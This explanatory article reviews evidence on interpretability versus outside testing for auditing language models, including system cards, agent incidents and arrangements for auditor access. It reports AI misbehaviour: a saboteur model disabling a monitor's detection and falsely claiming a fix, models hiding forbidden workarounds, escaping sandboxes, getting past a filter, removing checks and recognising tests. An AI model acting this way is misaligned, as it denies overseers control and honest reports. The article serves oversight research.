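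The gradient result is solid but small. On the hardest rules, with four facts, every method scored between about 57% and 61%. When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right facts by 16.8 points compared with having no tool. It raised the agent's accuracy in predicting decisions by only 4.7 points, partly because the agent still had to work out the thresholds. A plain program that listed decision trees consistent with the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, level with relevance patching. The program had an advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree. But the comparison shows that in a task this well defined, better analysis of the outputs can help as much as inspecting the model's internals.

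### How far outside testing gets alone

Some tests without inside tools still bear on the comparison, because they show how much is left for such tools to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a lighter version of the audit that the company runs before releasing a model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two others had not. Nobody trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage. When one of them had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was solved.

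Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from about 700 scenarios. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be a saboteur and each harmless model less than 50% likely.

The automated part flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but summarising the results hid this evidence. In a made-up example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 8 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.06, too close to 2 to stand out. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

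The audit is good evidence that reading transcripts can catch a model that misbehaves openly and sometimes writes down its intention. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. No version of the audit used tools for inspecting the model's internals, so it can't show whether they would have helped.

Outside testing also did well on much smaller networks with a limited set of inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on 25 facts about stroke patients to predict death or disability, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

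For two neural networks without planted flaws, the researchers also gave Astra the weights. Its descriptions then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found that language models did as well without seeing the weights, in simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights.

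Astra had an easier job than an auditor of a chatbot, because the prompt named the kinds of flaw to look for and a program can cover 25 inputs far more thoroughly than anyone can cover all possible texts. Astra also reported many other problems, which AuditBench would not have penalised. It reported an average of 17 problems per audit on the clean models, more than on the flawed ones. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small.

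### Explaining ordinary behaviour

In all these experiments, somebody planted the flaw. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead at odd things that models do without anyone having trained them to. In August 2026 they described a procedure, CHIVE, that finds such behaviour and tests its causes from outside:

1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times.
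2. Another model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model, had to explain the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The code adds the second number to a random value below the first, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The parameter names had misled the model, because when the agent renamed them `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 answers.

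Edits of this kind provide known answers for scoring inside tools on natural behaviour. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Some instances of this agent could also use SAEs, activation oracles or a natural language autoencoder on the target model.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 depending on the settings, and every margin of error included zero. Results were similar with a second target model, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions got no better.

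The tools' readings usually described both the odd behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change. But among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's readings included the causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. For the function, a reading might include "range" and "maximum", which the agent could already see in the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues think such tools do better on planted flaws because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave traces unrelated to the prompt. If a model trained to keep a secret word has that word active while it greets a user, an auditor can spot it as out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is normally in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. They describe the uplift in earlier games as clear, but in AuditBench it was clear for only one of the four kinds of target, so the contrast may be less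 sharp than they suggest.

The result covers only part of what inside access allows, because the agents could read activations but not change them. Intervening on the model would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This rule excludes steering and patching, the inside methods best suited to questions about causes. The researchers also kept only behaviour that a clean edit could explain. An auditor can test such behaviour by running the edit, and a full investigation costs one or two dollars. Inside tools would matter most where no such edit exists, as when an auditor wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's answer.

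#### Ideas that a good guess would have reached

Karvonen and colleagues also examined natural language autoencoders as a source of hypotheses, using four published cases. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the cases were published, and asked for the five most likely causes. In one case, the early version of Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in Russian. Opus 4.5 named the faulty training data within its first three guesses in six of ten tries, and Opus 4.1 did so in all ten. For the model that ignored a rigged calculator, both Opus models gave the right cause as their first guess in all ten tries.

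This weakens the claim that the autoencoder found causes nobody would have thought of. It matters less for the tool's practical value, since an engineer with five plausible guesses still has to choose which to pursue, and a reading that favours one saves work. The test also started from a description of the odd behaviour, so it doesn't cover an auditor scanning a new model without knowing what is odd about it.

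### Model organisms that are unlike real models

Training a flaw into a model can damage the rest of the model, and the damage can change what the tools find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three requirements for a model with a trained-in flaw. It must show the flaw when it should and not otherwise. It must keep the original model's abilities. Its writing and activations must not show signs of tampering.

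They applied these to 80 of Pando's models. The released versions scored 86% of the original model's level on a test of conversation. They scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers then trained the same rules into new copies with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to become more useful in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Pando's finding that the logit lens adds nothing may therefore be partly due to the damage to its models.

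A second set of 19 models, with harmless quirks trained in by up to seven methods, gave similar results. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and how well the logit lens revealed its quirk was 0.76.

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively, or giving Asian patients low doses. An agent had up to 15 turns to audit each of 163 such models, and each request for an inside reading used two turns. All three inside tools tested improved the audit of models with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the average score on models with the age bias by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5.

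The agent's performance without inside tools correlated strongly (0.79) with whether a model mentioned the bias when reasoning aloud. The elicitation confounder thus also appears in models that nobody had trained to explain themselves in any particular way.

More realistic models were sometimes easier to read and sometimes harder, so researchers can't simply correct for realism. Among models with the racial bias, an inside tool found more of the bias in those that kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it found less in those that kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that the loss of knowledge or ability causes the differences.

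One of their remedies is to move the finished weights part of the way back to the original model's:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

Moving back towards the original model restored medical accuracy, but in a model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. Earlier work had recommended mixing ordinary conversations into the training to remove traces of the flaw from the activations. This remedy failed here because there were hardly any traces to remove, and it made the models' reasoning look less natural.

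### Adding to outside tests and replacing them

In AuditBench, Pando, the counterfactual tests and the medical audits, every agent that received inside readings also saw what the model wrote or decided, so these experiments can measure what inspection adds to outside testing. They show that it can add something, though how much varies with the tool, the investigator and the target's training. A positive result, such as the audit without training data, shows that a discovery is possible, while a null result applies only to the tools and agents tested and may not hold for better ones.

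These four studies cannot show whether inspection could replace outside testing, because none of them had a group of auditors who saw only the internals. Such a group would need the same budget as a group that saw only the outputs. The experiment would also need some models without planted flaws, so that false accusations counted against both groups, and flawed models from several kinds of training. Researchers would still need the models' behaviour to check the auditors' answers, as Pando does when it compares each predicted decision with the real one.

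## How developers and auditors use internal evidence

In those experiments, the researchers had planted the flaw or already knew about the odd behaviour. A developer deciding whether to release a model has neither advantage. Developers publish part of their reasoning in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Anthropic's cards include readings of activations as well as test scores, so a reader can look for cases where those readings changed a decision.

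### Models that recognise tests

In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model regularly wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers wanted to know whether its good behaviour depended on this suspicion. Using transcripts of misalignment tests, they compared snapshots of the model from the start and end of post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant. Some of the SAE features whose activity had grown most responded to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Suppressing random features did not have a comparable effect.

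So some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test, or on something similar. But suppressing a feature for suspicious content may also make a model more gullible in general, which could cause bad behaviour for a different reason. Anthropic still judged the model an improvement on its predecessors and released it, but the finding had more effect on later training. Anthropic suspected that training scenarios resembling its own misalignment tests had taught the model to spot those tests, so it left the scenarios out when it trained Claude Opus 4.5.

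The problem returned with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research tested two early checkpoints from outside and found no glaring misalignment, but it declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo thought its tests could provide little evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model anyway. Internal evidence was more useful for tracking down particular faults in early snapshots of Opus 4.6, such as its unprompted use of Russian, than for determining whether the model was aligned.

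The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes early snapshots that occasionally used forbidden workarounds and then hid them. Anthropic's researchers found features related to concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion in the activations from these incidents, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. They concluded that the model had registered its actions as deceptive. That is plausible, but a "concealment" feature might also be active whenever a situation involves something hidden, no matter who is hiding it.

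*Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Anthropic at first gave it only to firms that could use it to patch software. Outside tests are enough to establish that kind of ability without internal evidence.

#### Fewer escapes, more suspicion

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

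| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Mythos 5.2 may have become less willing to escape, or it may recognise tests more often, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. The Opus 5.5 results are a little reassuring, because it escaped about as rarely while voicing suspicion less often. A better check would be to repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, suppressing the features for suspicion and counting the escapes again.

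Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability. Because it combined all four into one judgement, nobody outside the company can tell whether the rating would have been different without the interpretability evidence.

Outside testers may not get the same model as customers. thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the underlying model, which was better at AI research than the released one. A stronger early version gives a cautious estimate of dangerous abilities, but not of honesty or obedience, which later training may have changed.

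Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that do a lot of "metagaming" (reasoning about what an evaluator is looking for) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. For example, a model might treat a warning as an obstacle in a puzzle and try to get round it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even though the rates differed from those in real use.

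### Written reasoning that reveals less

Most monitoring of language models relies on what they write. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers, and a second model can check this text for signs of trouble. This method doesn't require access to activations and can catch a plan before the model acts on it.

A model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about a quarter of those cases.

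A model's monitorability is how well someone can predict its relevant behaviour from what it writes. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed scoring this by multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor flags by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good cases. The researchers also found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

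Two newer models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning than earlier ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He also reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Neither finding means that the models are hiding anything, but a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read, and both harmless and harmful shortcuts may go unwritten.

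#### Anthropic's new priorities

In an update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, describes a large shift in the team's work. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand a network's mechanisms. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

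One of Lindsey's reasons for looking inside models is that they are becoming harder to monitor. If their outputs and written reasoning reveal less, developers will need white-box monitors, which read activations directly. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to find out why and explain it to the public.

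Developers already use white-box monitors for one routine task, detecting harmful requests from users. In January 2026, Anthropic described a safeguard in which a probe on Claude's activations screens every conversation for harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons, and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. Google DeepMind has put similar probes into Gemini. In both cases the danger comes from the user, and a developer can collect or write thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests.

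Misalignment that a model never puts into words is much harder to monitor because, as with deception probes, researchers lack reliable labels for measuring how often a monitor misses it. Anthropic's evidence from Mythos Preview is encouraging because the features were consistent with plainly deceptive actions, but it came from incidents that people had already found.

### Investigating the agent incidents

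In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Investigators can tell from the logs of such an incident which commands the model ran, but not whether it believed the target was real. Knowingly attacking a real organisation is worse than attacking one in the mistaken belief that it is part of an exercise, though the commands may be identical.

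Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its situation drove the decision, and that his team has put a lot of work into them. The team contributed to Anthropic's *Alignment* research programme, whose published investigations include an assessment of the cybersecurity incidents and an October 2026 report on unintended actions in tests and internal use.

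After an incident, an investigator can reproduce a model's activations even if nobody recorded them, provided the developer has kept the parameters and the exact text that the model read and wrote, including hidden reasoning and everything that tools returned. Running that text through the network again produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If the incident happened during reinforcement learning, the parameters must come from the checkpoint that was acting at the time. The investigator can then alter a sentence in the text, or suppress a feature, and see whether the model would still have run the command under investigation.

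The best-known investigation used text. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined what the agents had done and written. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed more at finding out how the test's scorer worked than at stealing the answers.

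According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had six days on site. Reading everything in that time would have meant almost 3,900 messages and files per person per day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' findings often left out key details, or were wrong or overconfident.

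The finding about motive is therefore a reasonable interpretation of a very large record, and activations might have supported or undermined it. But the size of the record makes it hard to choose what to inspect. Investigators would first have to find the few messages where agents decided to attack, and then examine what the agents' activations represented there.

Developers can sometimes explain a model's behavior from the record of its actions, without inspecting the model's internals. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent had applied the instruction to the alerts as well. An engineer could test this explanation by rewording the instruction and running the task again.

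### What the pauses were for

Both companies paused some of their training after these incidents. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for models close to deployment for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Earlier in August, it had stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

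On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Most of these measures concern what an agent can reach and how quickly somebody notices, so the time seems to have gone mainly to containment and monitoring. An engineer can close a gap in a filter without knowing why the agent went through it. Some inspection took place in the same months, when outsiders read the Hugging Face records and Anthropic's interpretability team worked on the company's own incidents. But neither company is known to have required an explanation of what had happened inside the model before restarting.

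Fixing the filter before studying the model is defensible, because a filter that works will stop an agent whatever its motive, and engineers can test it in an afternoon. To find out whether training is making the next agent more inclined to look for gaps, however, they would have to study the model and its training.

OpenAI also based its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra on the model's behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests.

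In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI writes that it counts "misalignment flags" from one training step to the next and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. It also gives AI auditors a large amount of compute to provoke bad behaviour. The auditors change a task, watch the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These methods rely on what models do and write, so they don't require anyone to interpret activations. They do require access to checkpoints and internal records, which outsiders usually lack.

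### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing to train frontier models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. The developer has to show why the risk is acceptable, whereas under ordinary testing a model can go ahead if nobody finds a problem.

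In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Outside tests can support the first two arguments fairly directly. Internal evidence would matter most for the third, because a model that behaves well only under observation can produce the same test results as a trustworthy one.

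Making the case before training is difficult because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer would presumably have to argue from the previous model and the controls around the training run, then update the argument as checkpoints arrive. A checkpoint that behaved unlike earlier ones would be a reason to stop and rewrite the case.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives an idea of what an auditor would check. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developer:

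1. Training did not reward it.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If monitors raise no alarm in 30,000 working sessions and would catch every attempt, the developer can say with 95% confidence that attempts occur in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 sessions. If the monitors catch only one attempt in ten, that limit rises to about 1 in 1,000. If they rely on written reasoning that models no longer need to write, nobody knows which limit applies.

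The fourth claim can therefore fail even when no model has misbehaved. Astra's lower monitorability weakens a safety case even if no transcript shows misbehavior. White-box monitors are one way to repair the argument, if someone can measure how much misbehavior they catch.

### The argument over access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't evaluate a model rigorously through queries alone. An auditor with access to the internals can run gradient-guided attacks, or train the model further to uncover capabilities that its refusals hide. A model may refuse every question about a toxin in testing but answer them after an hour of fine-tuning, which anyone who steals the weights could do. The auditor can also study parts of the system separately and look for the cause of a failure. Training data and documentation help the auditor decide where to look.

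One objection to giving auditors access to a model's internals is that it puts trade secrets at risk. A developer can reduce that risk by granting de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on its own servers, or by having auditors work on site under a contract. Financial auditors handle confidential records on similar terms.

The main argument for outside tests is that customers use a model together with its instructions, filters and tools, and only a test of the whole system measures what that combination does. Another team can repeat such a test, and a member of the public can understand the result. To accept a claim that a feature represents deception, readers have to trust the feature's label. Inside tools also have a mixed record in the experiments with planted flaws. In AuditBench, the best tools worked just by prompting the model and reading its text.

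A worrying reading of a model's activations is a good reason to look further even if the model passes every test, but no reading can excuse a model that helps a tester build a weapon. Outside testing is therefore the minimum for an audit. This is compatible with the claim by Casper and colleagues, whose title describes black-box access as insufficient, not unnecessary. Their strongest argument is that gradient-guided attacks and fine-tuning use the internals to produce better evidence about behaviour. This argument doesn't depend on interpretability, because an auditor can judge the results without knowing what any feature means.

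### What outside auditors can see

Auditors had tested unfinished models before 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised auditors access closer to an employee's. In late September they also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditing.

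Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

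Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions they may challenge publicly. METR is at the third level, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

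OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. These are the main terms of their work there:

| Assessor | Time | Subject | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly subvert oversight, and whether monitors would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, flagged behaviour | OpenAI approves the staff they can talk to |
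| METR | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | One run, in the first phase |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety-case documents | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
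| Goodfire | Not stated | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, read with Goodfire's own software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Much of this access is to documents, records and staff, which Casper and colleagues would call outside-the-box access. Sampling from a checkpoint means running it and reading its output, so METR can study a training run in detail with only black-box access to each checkpoint. METR still learns more this way than by testing only the finished model, because it can see when a behaviour appeared and what training was rewarding at the time.

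Goodfire is the only assessor whose published task centres on activations, and its independence is also the easiest to question. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also notes a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire plans to publish some of its findings, but a public audit of internals would need an assessor whose first duty is to people outside the company being audited.

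#### Objections to the terms

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help outsiders find blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a company under investigation should not have the final say over what investigators see.

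Apollo can at least report on these limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

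Even auditors with generous access can be prevented from publishing much of their evidence. In its first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

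#### Rules and evidence

Unlike the accord and the companies' pledges, which are voluntary, the European Union's AI Act is binding. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give evaluators adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions. The code does not specify when access to activations is appropriate, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree and both claim to follow it. The Act separately lets the European Commission request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, to conduct its own evaluation.

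The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed conditions that go further on some points. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

An auditor who wants to check a claim about a model's internals needs the checkpoint behind the claim, the exact text it was given, the probe or dictionary the developer used, and the results on ordinary conversations for comparison. The developer could keep all of this on its own servers and let the auditor run new inputs there. With a system card alone, the auditor can read that a feature for concealment was active but can't tell how often it is active when nothing is wrong.
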